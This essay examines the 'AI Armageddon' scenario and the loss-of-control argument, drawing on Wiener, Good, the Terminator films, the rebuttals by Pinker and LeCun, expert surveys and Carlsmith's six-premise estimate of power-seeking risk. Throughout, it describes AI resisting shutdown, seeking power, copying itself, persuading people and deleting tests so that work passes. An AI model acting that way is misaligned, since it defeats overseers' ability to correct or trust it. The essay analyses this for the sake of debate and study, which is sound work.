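# The "AI Armageddon" scenario and the strongest argument that people could lose control of AI

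## The scenario and the terms of the dispute

In the popular "AI Armageddon" scenario, computers outgrow human intelligence, refuse orders and use weapons to destroy or rule people. Many researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have a related worry about what they call loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, stop or redirect AI systems and have no clear way to regain that ability. The two ideas rest on different premises, so a good argument against the Armageddon scenario may not refute the worry about control. Newspapers, film audiences and some scientists often treat the two as one idea.

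The risk of human extinction from AI made headlines in September 2026. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and accused it and his earlier employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on laboratories and governments to cooperate in pacing the technology. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, attributes that month's alarm largely to these statements. However, a probability of extinction gives little information about how extinction would happen.

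### Five claims in one story

Taken apart, the Armageddon scenario makes five claims:

1. Machines come to surpass people in intelligence.
2. They thereby gain a will of their own.
3. They refuse human orders.
4. They command weapons.
5. They destroy people, or rule them.

Most versions of the scenario combine three properties that a machine could have separately. War Room, a publication of the US Army War College, describes "a sentient machine with lethal capabilities and a motivation to destroy humans". A guided missile has lethal capabilities, but nobody thinks it is sentient.

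The scenario depends mostly on the word "thereby", the step from being smarter to having a will. Machines that surpassed us but had no will of their own would be a superb tool, and the danger would come from whoever controlled them. A machine with a will but no great intelligence would be disobedient, but people could outwit it. Refusing orders adds little once a machine has a will, because a machine whose wishes conflict with an order already has a reason to refuse it. Machines could also get weapons without being intelligent, since armed forces may connect weapons to quite stupid computers. Whether the machines would win is a serious question, but it only comes up if there is something to fight about. There is plenty of evidence that machines are getting smarter, but it does not by itself support the claim that this gives them a will.

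Popular versions usually argue by analogy. *AI Goes Rogue*, on the website of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, points out that humans dominate the Earth because they are smarter than other species, and infers that a superintelligent computer could dominate humans. That possibility is fair to raise, but the analogy doesn't explain where a computer would get an equivalent of the hunger, fear and rivals that our ancestors had long before they had spears. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge concludes even more quickly that a machine far more intelligent than us would no more be our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

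Sceptics have identified the same weak step in the argument. Jan Krikke, writing in Asia Times, reconstructs the reasoning this way: intelligence implies the ability to form goals, goals imply agency, agency implies will, and will implies the possibility of domination. He thinks Westerners inherited this reasoning from Descartes and his successors and now project it onto software. He may be right about Descartes, which would explain why people believe the reasoning, but it would still be an open question whether any of the steps holds.

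### The films, and the warnings before them

Two films of the 1980s did much to shape the popular image of an AI Armageddon. In *WarGames* (1983), many missile officers fail to turn their launch keys in a surprise drill, so engineers replace the officers with a supercomputer called WOPR. A teenager who thinks he has hacked into a games company starts a game of Global Thermonuclear War. WOPR cannot tell the simulation from the real thing. It keeps playing after he disconnects, and when the generals call off their retaliation, it starts working out the launch codes. Nobody can log in to cancel, and cutting the power would launch all the missiles. WOPR then plays tic-tac-toe against itself and gets draw after draw. It runs through its war plans, finds no winner there either, concludes that "the only winning move is not to play", and stops.

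In *WarGames*, the computer WOPR commands weapons and ignores orders to stop because it is still trying to win the game that a boy asked it to play. The plot is useful here because the computer never rebels. People misremember the ending. Krikke describes the winning move as mutual annihilation, and The Nation's *The Future of AI Is War* says the boy disables the computer, but neither happens in the film.

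*The Terminator* (1984) and its 1991 sequel supplied the idea of an AI that becomes self-aware. In the films, the US military gives a computer network called Skynet control of strategic defence. Skynet learns rapidly and becomes "self-aware", and its operators panic and try to shut it down. It then fires missiles at Russia, correctly expecting that the Russian counterattack will destroy its enemies in the US. This story contains all five claims and is the version most people have in mind.

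The scientific warnings are a generation older. In a December 1959 lecture, Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued against the belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) uses checkers programs as its example. Such a program scored each possible move by a set of weights, then reviewed past games and adjusted the weights to fit the games that ended in wins. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer, who understood the method but could not foresee how the program would play.

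The rest of the argument has two parts, speed and literalness. A machine may finish its task long before anyone understands what it is doing, and then being able to switch it off is little help, because the operator does not know in time that he should. Wiener compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but send back no information about where his limbs are, so he falls over. A machine may also do exactly what it was told and still cause harm, as when the sorcerer's apprentice nearly drowns in the water he ordered, or a bottle factory set to maximise output bankrupts its owner by making bottles nobody will buy. Since we may not be able to interfere once such a machine is running, Wiener wrote, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one "which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

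He also applied this to nuclear war, 23 years before the film *WarGames* used most of the same idea. Nobody could train a learning machine on real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. Its makers would have to train it on war games, and if the scoring rules differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of the country's survival.

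No machine in the lecture becomes conscious or hates anyone, but Wiener comes close to the scenario's disputed step in one passage. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", he wrote, and he recalled the clever Greek slave who must often have ended up managing his Roman master. This is the weakest part of the lecture, because the Greek had wishes of his own before he was enslaved, whereas the bottle factory does its damage without having any.

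The British statistician Irving John Good opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a still better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but no one did.

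That proviso is the only warning in the famous passage, which doesn't explain what would make a machine less than docile. Good (1962) had earlier touched on one possible cause, remarking that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. He proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He treated such a motive as a minor design problem, and he wanted only one such machine, under the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

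### The quarrel over The Terminator

Researchers who worry about AI have mostly tried to distance their concerns from the films. In March 2021 the podcast host Matt Yglesias played a clip of *Terminator 2* and asked the journalist Kelsey Piper whether that was for real. She replied that AI risk does not look much like *Terminator*, and that a story about robots with "a deep loathing for humanity" is ridiculous. The writer Sam Harris had called spontaneous malice a "cartoon fear" in a 2018 conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to keep very capable AI safe. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that nobody sensible on his side expects processors to spontaneously develop a desire to be nasty.

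A pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, skluug, who claims no expertise whatever, went back and read the dialogue. Skynet does not loathe anyone. In the first film it "saw all people as a threat, not just the ones on the other side". In the second it fights back when its operators reach for the plug. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, turns on its crew for a similar reason, having learned that they may shut it down and so endanger the mission. On this reading the films dramatise what the researchers fear, and it is both dishonest and bad strategy to deny the likeness. (Some people never denied it. *Controlling Super-Intelligent Machines* (1991), in a Canadian AI newsletter, called *Colossus*, a story about a computer that runs the American nuclear arsenal, a plausible scenario.)

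skluug concedes a fair amount. The time travel is silly. The war between humans and machines is far too even, since a truly superior intelligence would not leave its enemies a sporting chance. And many researchers expect something other than one system that suddenly becomes dangerous. Even there the distance from the films can be smaller than it looks. The news site Vox, in an article that explicitly rejected the *Terminator* comparison, took the safety researcher Paul Christiano's talk of AI systems gaining "influence" to mean persuasion. Christiano answered that control of the military was one of his central examples.

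Piper and Harris were wrong to describe Skynet as motivated by hatred, and skluug is right to correct them. But skluug's defence doesn't address Skynet's self-awareness. In *Terminator 2*, the panic begins as soon as Skynet becomes self-aware, so audiences will naturally assume that self-awareness is the cause. The plot would work without it. A system with an objective, control of the missiles and operators about to switch it off would be enough, if such a system would in fact treat the operators as an obstacle. Whether it would is a question about means and ends, which people can debate without settling what Skynet feels.

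### What the words mean

Much of the dispute is about the phrase "a will of its own", which can mean conscious wanting or only that a machine pursues something nobody intended. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, a reply to two prominent critics, contrasts the two resulting scenarios. In the first, AI becomes more human-like as it gets smarter, develops pride or resentment, and rebels. In the second, which MIRI attributes to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, AI simply gets better at prediction and planning, until the plans that score best involve treating people as resources or competition.

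**Intelligence** here means skill at finding effective ways to achieve goals across many kinds of task. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom MIRI quotes, describes it as "the ability to make high-quality decisions", with quality measured by expected results. Calling a system intelligent in this sense does not imply that it has feelings or any particular goal.

**Consciousness** is subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be the system. The films use "self-aware" for both this and merely having information about oneself, as a laptop does when it reports its battery level. Researchers use **strategic awareness** to mean having a model of the world, including oneself and the people in charge, that is good enough to plan with. A system with strategic awareness may or may not be conscious.

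A **goal** is an outcome that a system's behaviour is organised to bring about, and **agency** is the capacity to choose actions for the sake of such outcomes. Both come in degrees. A rough test is whether the system tries another way to reach the outcome when something gets in the way. A thermostat can only turn up the heating when someone opens a window, but a hungry cat that finds a door shut will try the window, then the neighbours' houses. A system can have a goal in this sense without wanting anything as a human does, so the definition is compatible with Krikke's objection that an optimising program wants nothing in the human sense.

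An **AI agent** is a system that takes a series of actions in pursuit of an objective, using tools such as a browser or a command line. In late 2026, a person can ask an agent to fix a fault in a large program and leave it to work, unlike a chatbot, which answers and then waits. The underlying model writes a command, other software executes it and returns the output to the model, and the loop repeats, often for hours. In this way the agent searches the files, changes the code, runs the tests and tries something else when they fail. Agents also look things up online, operate ordinary websites, send messages and pass parts of a job to other agents. They still make mistakes that a competent person would not, and what they can access depends on the passwords and permissions that people give them.

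Four familiar things show how far these properties come apart:

| | Range of skill | What the behaviour tends to bring about | Conscious? | Model of itself and of people in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | One adjustment | A set temperature | Almost nobody thinks so | None |
| Chess program | Superhuman, at one game | Checkmate | Almost nobody thinks so | None |
| Cat | Moderate, across a cat's life | Food, safety, comfort | Very widely accepted | Some, of a practical kind |
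| AI agent of 2026 | Broad and uneven, mostly on computers | The task it receives, more or less | Disputed | Considerable, from training data and instructions |

The words "more or less" raise the issue of **misalignment**, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. If someone asks an agent to make a program pass its tests and the agent deletes the tests, the agent is misaligned, as in Wiener's example of the bottles. The owner has not lost control, however, because they can restore the file and change the instructions. Being outplayed by a machine is not loss of control in the sense used here either. The maker of the checkers program lost to it but could still turn off the machine, although Wiener said the program had escaped its maker's "completely effective control".

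## The case for dismissing the scenario

The best-known argument for dismissing the Armageddon scenario is that machines may surpass us in intelligence, but this would not make them want to rule us. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, made this argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They think we confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two were linked in our own history. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence was key to social dominance and helped individuals reproduce.

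The argument for dismissing the scenario starts by defining intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal. Intelligence in this sense doesn't determine what the goal is. Natural selection gave animals their goals, building the drive to survive and reproduce into even very simple nervous systems. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct. The argument concludes that their intelligence can serve whatever goals we set, and that they would have no reason of their own to take over the world.

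Zador and LeCun support this by comparing intelligent species. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and only the males compete. Since the females are presumably no less intelligent, Zador and LeCun suspect that testosterone, rather than intelligence, drives the competition. They add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

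This argument is against the scenario's claim that machines gain a will of their own by becoming smarter. Without that claim, there is also little reason to expect machines to refuse orders. The argument does not address the claim about weapons. Zador and LeCun think people will almost certainly weaponise AI, and they imagine armies of superintelligent robots fighting a third world war with people still in command.

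The first three steps are hard to fault, but the fourth doesn't follow from them. The evolutionary argument shows only that machines have no inborn desire for power. A machine without a survival instinct can still pursue something its makers never meant, as Wiener's bottle factory does. The male elephants are also an awkward example, because they fight in order to mate, so dominance is a means to something else. Control might be useful in the same way to a machine with a quite different goal, which is roughly what Stuart Russell and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio replied to LeCun.

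The psychologist Steven Pinker had already published a similar argument in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), where he accuses the pessimists of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He finds it telling that few of them imagine AI developing along female lines, able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate. He returned to the argument in 2018 in *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his book *Enlightenment Now* published in Popular Science. He points out that jet planes fly better than eagles, but nobody expects them to swoop down and carry off cattle. An AI designed by engineers, he argues, could just as easily think like a shmoo, a comic-strip creature that happily barbecues itself for people to eat.

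Pinker's general point is that being smart is not the same as wanting something. Worried researchers agree, and their orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. They treat this as a reason for concern, because if intelligence doesn't supply good goals either, someone has to make sure the machine has them.

### Whether a clever machine could do much

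Pinker also attacks the scenario's first and last claims, that machines will surpass us in intelligence and that they will then destroy or rule us. He thinks both wrongly assume that an agent with enough intelligence can solve any problem. In his view, intelligence is a collection of devices for different problems, and the knowledge they need comes from dealing with the world one domain at a time. A faster processor doesn't make experiments finish sooner. He says a machine without human help would remain "an impotent brain in a vat", because making better chips also takes factories, energy and imported materials.

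Engineers would meanwhile be adding safeguards, as they did for table saws and space heaters, and testing the machine at every stage. Society would restrain it too. Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, cites surveillance as evidence. Governments guillotined and jailed dissenting thinkers in the age of quills and inkwells, whereas rich democracies have long been able to put a camera in every bedroom and have not done so. He concludes that norms and institutions decide what technology does to us. That is a fair reading of the history he cites, but in each case the technology did what its owners wanted, and the open question was how they would choose to use it.

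Pinker's claims about timing have aged worst. In 2015 he described progress in AI as "hype-defyingly slow", and in 2018 he knew of no project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities. Several large companies now openly pursue it. His point about testing doesn't depend on those claims, but it holds only if people have enough time to test and the tests catch the problems that matter.

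Pinker acknowledges a version of the worry without megalomaniac robots, in which a machine pursues a badly chosen goal too literally, such as by flooding a town to maintain the water level behind a dam. He calls such stories self-refuting. They assume that people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would be foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also assume that an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains would be too dim to understand an instruction. Today's chatbots partly vindicate him on the second point, because they have no trouble with "kill the light", his example of an order that only a robot in a television comedy would get wrong.

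But a machine can understand an instruction without being set up to carry it out as intended. The agent in the earlier example, which deletes the tests its program fails, may well be able to explain that the user wanted working code. Pinker's own principle that being smart is not the same as wanting something implies that a machine can know what people want without wanting it too.

Pinker comes closest to the researchers' argument when he asks whether an AI would deliberately disable its safeguards. "Why would it want to?" he writes, and answers with the passage about alpha males. Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, a post on the Alignment Forum, complain that after years of debate he still shows no familiarity with instrumental convergence. This is the claim that the same means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, are useful for many different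 final goals. The passage about safeguards supports their complaint. Pinker mentions a machine that commandeers energy, but he treats this as a goal that somebody programmed into it, not as a means to some other goal. He also leaves out the case where a safeguard prevents the machine from reaching its goal, which would give even a shmoo a reason to disable it.

### The dismissals of 2026

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said it was "complete nonsense" that AI will end humanity or destroy half of American jobs, in an interview that Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* reported on 23 July. He called such fears science fiction and said the greater danger is that they will scare workers and companies away from using AI. He wants policymakers to consult more than "one or two" chief executives, and not to restrict a technology because of scenarios that have not materialised.

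Most of this case concerns how fear affects policy, and all of that could be true even if the fear were justified. The only argument about the scenario itself is that it hasn't happened. That is some evidence against predictions of imminent doom, but a catastrophe that can happen only once cannot have a precedent.

The security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who works at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne and sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, is just as dismissive. In the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), an Associated Press story of 23 September, he says that the doomsday arguments "don't really hold water" and appeal to a childish style of thinking. He adds that the leading laboratories find them tempting because they help to recruit certain kinds of people. This may explain why the arguments are popular, but it doesn't identify a mistake in them.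 Sceptics can find a better point in the same story, where Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic helped set off that month's alarm, admits that he finds it very difficult to convey specific scenarios.

Many sceptics think the real danger is people misusing AI. According to the Los Angeles Times story, many AI researchers worry less about AI agents deciding to end humanity than about people, nations or groups using AI to wipe out their adversaries. Anthropic, for example, said it had blocked a request for help with a research proposal to make the chikungunya virus progressively more harmful. On this view, the scenario is right about weapons and may be right about mass death, but is wrong to depict machines as having a will and refusing orders. Misuse deserves at least as much attention as the sceptics give it. But the danger of misuse doesn't rule out the danger of losing control,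 and a malicious person could also start something he can't stop.

Franzen also holds this view and gives two reasons for not fearing the machines themselves. The first is that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value our existence. The second is that if one did attack us, we could fight back with comparably powerful AIs on our side. The first reason contradicts Pinker as well as Zador and LeCun. If intelligence brings no wishes at all, and therefore no wish to dominate, it also brings no affection for humanity. The second reason assumes that somebody has already learned how to build very powerful AIs that stay on our side, which worried researchers doubt.

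Both camps have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to the companies that Huang was implicitly criticising, and Axios notes that his good relations with the Trump administration have coincided with permission to resume some chip exports to China. He suspects some companies of hoping for regulations that suit them. Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* reports a similar charge from critics of OpenAI and Anthropic, who say the companies' safety campaigns could entrench their position in the market. These interests are a good reason to check what both camps say, but they don't make any of it false. Nor do they reliably favour exaggerating the danger, since warnings of catastrophe could also put customers off. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all put the chance of catastrophe at roughly 10–25% in interviews.

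### Three popular arguments

Critics of the extinction warnings have mostly made their case in interviews and opinion pieces, which tend to leave their premises unstated. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues write out the premises of three common arguments and test them. Most of the seven authors are academic philosophers, but Risto Uuk also works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, so the paper is not from a neutral party.

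The first argument is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as biased systems, misinformation and loss of privacy. Proponents say it feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for machines that don't exist yet. Swoboda and colleagues allow that there may be some trade-offs, but judge the argument largely unsupported. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation of the investment boom. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, the opposite of what the argument implies. Interest in AI ethics, as measured by online searches and funding, held steady or grew. This evidence is fairly thin too, but more basically, the scenario's five claims could all be true even if discussing them is a distraction.

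According to the argument from human frailty, AI can threaten our existence only where people are careless, greedy, malicious or short-sighted. We already have good reasons to guard against those failings, and doing so would also reduce the existential risk. On this view, we have little need to spend much on studying takeovers by superintelligent machines.

Swoboda and colleagues object that human frailty may not be necessary for every such disaster. Researchers working separately might act sensibly and still produce something dangerous when somebody combines their results. A defender can answer that combining the results without due care is itself a frailty. But then every technological accident counts as human frailty, and the premise becomes trivially true and useless for deciding what to do. And to find out which failings matter most, people would have to study the same scenarios that,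 according to the argument, they should ignore. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that better human conduct would reduce many serious risks, but that this doesn't make work on the extreme scenarios unnecessary. This is the most convincing part of the paper.

The third argument is that people will have many chances to intervene. They could choose not to build a superintelligence, keep control of the resources it needs, avoid automating the whole economy, deny it access to weapons, or switch it off. Pinker's advice about an unstoppable doomsday computer was "Don't build one". Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, suggested in 2016 that people would notice an AI exterminating them and turn off the computers. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk, though mainly from misuse. This argument applies to the later steps of the scenario, where machines refuse orders, get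 weapons and win.

Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists offer little protection. They argue that it could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into computer systems and store copies of itself in many places. It would also expect an attempt to switch it off, and Russell, in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, had already mocked critics who assume that such machines would be too stupid to think of that. But this reply relies heavily on defining a superintelligence as far better than people in virtually every domain, including planning and persuasion. Once a reader grants that such a machine exists, it nearly follows that people could not stop it. Pinker doubts that one could exist, and nothing in the reply should change his mind.

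The argument that people could lose control is stronger at the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence. To stop there, people would have to recognise that the next system was dangerous, though new abilities are hard to predict, and rival companies and countries would then have to agree to stop. No leading laboratory joined the pause that the 2023 letter asked for. Several executives had endorsed slowing down by September 2026, so agreement may be more achievable than it looked, though endorsing a slowdown is much easier than carrying one out.

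### Whether the sceptics have met the argument

Expert estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from LeCun's 0% to nearly 100%. One possible explanation is that many sceptics have only heard the film version of the scenario. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by emailing a survey to 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About 10% replied, giving 111 respondents. Two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. They rated their familiarity with eight technical terms and their agreement with nine statements about AI.

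Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, while 63% had at most heard of it. (The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all, which does not match its results.) The respondents' beliefs fell into two clusters, one that AI is a controllable tool and the other that it is an uncontrollable agent. People who knew the term well were less likely to agree that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own (29% against 41% of the rest). They were also less likely to say that people overstate the catastrophic risks, although that correlation was weak (−0.23).

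Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain more of the scepticism than real disagreement does. But the data would fit equally well if people who were already worried sought out the literature. He also had respondents read a short passage, either one of three warnings about technology or a news article that did not mention AGI or extinction. Their opinions changed too little to count as an effect. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the theory that sceptics are merely unfamiliar with the literature.

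The average answers of each group suggest that the disagreement lies somewhere else. On Field's scale, 1 means strong disagreement and 5 strong agreement:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
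| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

Only about ten safety researchers took part, so the exact figures in their column are unreliable. Still, the groups gave similar answers on whether machines will develop drives for self-preservation and control, the claim that Zador, LeCun and Pinker dispute. They differed widely on whether people could simply switch the machines off. Knowing the jargon also seems to matter less than Field implies, since 51% of all respondents expected such drives to emerge, though most barely knew the term for the theory behind that prediction.

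A much larger study of what experts say in public found a similar pattern. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, first released in December 2025 and revised in September 2026) used several language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. The models then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for the premises they disagreed on. About 40% of these basic disagreements were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts, and only 11% about values. Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and the human reviewers checked how well the models extracted arguments but not how they classified disagreements.

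In the study, five optimists gave the evolutionary argument, eight argued that the risk comes from human misuse, and ten saw no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Four of the pessimists described a hostile uprising like Skynet's, so people who dismiss that scenario are responding to a view some pessimists hold. But twelve described a system whose goals conflict with human survival and which seeks resources and its own preservation to achieve those goals. That argument doesn't depend on an evolved desire for power, so the elephant example doesn't rebut it.

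Some sceptics do have an answer. According to Koçak and colleagues, LeCun argued in his own appearance on the podcast that AI will improve gradually, that countermeasures have followed every earlier technology, and that people will have AI assistants at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them. Koçak and colleagues compared his arguments with those of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks control of superintelligence is impossible in the long run. They found that both men treated extinction as unacceptable and agreed about what AI can do now, but disagreed about whether it will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people would get a second chance after a serious failure.

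## What the loss-of-control argument claims in its strongest form

In its strongest form, the argument claims only that there is a serious chance of people losing control of AI. This assumes less than the claim that AI will certainly kill everyone, so it is more likely to be true. Someone who makes the more alarming claim has to show that a machine will pursue something incompatible with human life, that it will be able to get it, and that nobody will stop it in time. There can be a serious chance of losing control even if every one of those steps is in doubt.

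Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) sets out a version of this more modest kind. Carlsmith, who then worked on existential risk at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, divides the argument into six premises and gives each a probability. The philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the same line of reasoning under the name "the Problem of Power-Seeking". Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep resources, access or freedom of action beyond what a system's overseers intended. The argument is that power helps with most goals, so a capable AI with the wrong goals would have a reason to seek it and to resist people who tried to take it away.

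### Which systems the argument is about

Carlsmith's argument applies only to systems that meet three conditions. The first is advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, political strategy or persuasion. The second is agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. The third is strategic awareness: its model represents with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people. Such a system could predict about as well as a person could what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off, and it would use those predictions in its plans.

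AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans ahead but has no strategic awareness, because it models only the game. A thermostat does not plan at all. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request isn't planning in this sense either, unless it writes the plan to further some objective.

These conditions leave out much of what people usually associate with dangerous AI. The system doesn't have to be good at everything, improve itself or have one fixed goal for life. It can also be made up of several programs. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive's job this way. One program proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of judges would call them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides them into tasks. Together they plan how to make the company rich, though no single program has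 that goal.

He also avoids the question of whether a machine "really" plans. He requires only that it behave enough like a planner for people to predict its behaviour by assuming that it plans, as chess players do when they ask what their computer opponent is trying to do.

### Carlsmith's six premises

All six premises concern the years up to 2070, and each probability is conditional on the premises above it being true. The last column shows the product of the probabilities up to that row.

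| Premise | Probability in 2021 | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: people can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Difficulty: it is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Damage: some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
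| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: that loss drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith expects strong incentives to build machines that plan, mainly because planning is useful. Selling a product, running an experiment and winning an election all involve choosing actions for their results, and a machine that couldn't do this would be of limited use. It might also be cheapest to train a general planner and adapt it, even for jobs that don't need one, or planning might emerge in a sophisticated system without anyone wanting it. He counts these as incentives too, in the sense that people who want tables have an incentive to make flammable ones if flammable wood is the only material available. He left a 20% chance that narrower tools would be enough, because predictions that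 machines will need the same abilities as humans have often been wrong.

Under the difficulty premise, safe AI may be possible, but unsafe AI is much easier to build and looks good enough to use. "Unsafe" has a narrower meaning here than "misaligned." Carlsmith describes an AI that runs an electricity grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one of them during certain storms. This AI is misaligned and could do serious harm, but engineers can correct it. The AI would be far more dangerous if it also hacked into other computers to get better at supplying the first town, or resisted when engineers tried to take it off the grid.

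He gave this premise a probability of only 40%. Developers would train their systems not to seek power, at least where they could see it, and this might largely work. Ordinary testing would expose many failures before release, and companies that release dangerous products can expect lawsuits and regulation. But developers choose between systems by looking at how they behave, and have little direct control over which objectives produce the behaviour. A company with rivals close behind may also release a system it has doubts about.

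A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expected smaller failures to come first and serve as warnings, which is one reason he allowed a 35% chance that things would never get that bad. He gave only a 40% chance that failures on that scale would lead to permanent disempowerment. A power-seeking AI would still need computers, money and working infrastructure, while people tried to stop it, perhaps with the help of other AIs. Frightening failures can also change policy, as when nuclear accidents led the US and other countries to cut back on nuclear power. As a counterexample, he cites climate change, which was still getting worse when he wrote, even though scientists had first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and begun to form a consensus in the 1980s.

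The catastrophe premise is mostly a value judgement. It could be true even if everyone survived, because people could be left with no say in what happens to them. Carlsmith thinks it may eventually be right to share power with AIs, especially conscious and cooperative ones, but he wants people to make that choice deliberately.

### What the 5% is worth

The product of the six figures is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to about 5%. Halving any one of them halves the result. With the other figures unchanged, lowering the difficulty premise from 40% to 10% gives 1.3%, and raising it to 80% gives 10.3%. Being certain that disempowerment would be a catastrophe only raises the total to 5.4%. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about facts, in particular how hard it is to make these systems safe and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

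Carlsmith treats the total as a rough estimate. Low and high estimates for all the premises gave him results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also notes that most of his friends and colleagues worry about AI, which could bias him. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, put his own numbers into the six premises without looking at Carlsmith's. In the Alignment Newsletter, he reports getting 3%, which he would now correct to about 4%. It is mildly reassuring that two informed people reached such similar estimates, but they read the same argument divided into the same steps.

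Splitting the argument into premises may lower the final estimate, because people are often reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, and each extra premise tends to shrink the product. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a related complaint. Carlsmith asks what it would take for a catastrophe to happen, but the reviewer would rather ask what it would take to make one extremely unlikely. The second question makes safety look like the outcome that needs many things to go right. The review compares this with an objection from Nate Soares of MIRI, who thinks it may be more natural to treat the risk as a set of alternative routes to disaster.

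Carlsmith partly accepts this. A catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, so the product is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and he would add a percentage point or two. He also tried a version with three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, for a product of 4.6%. He admits this is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

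### What has changed since 2021

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen from 5% to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate premises.

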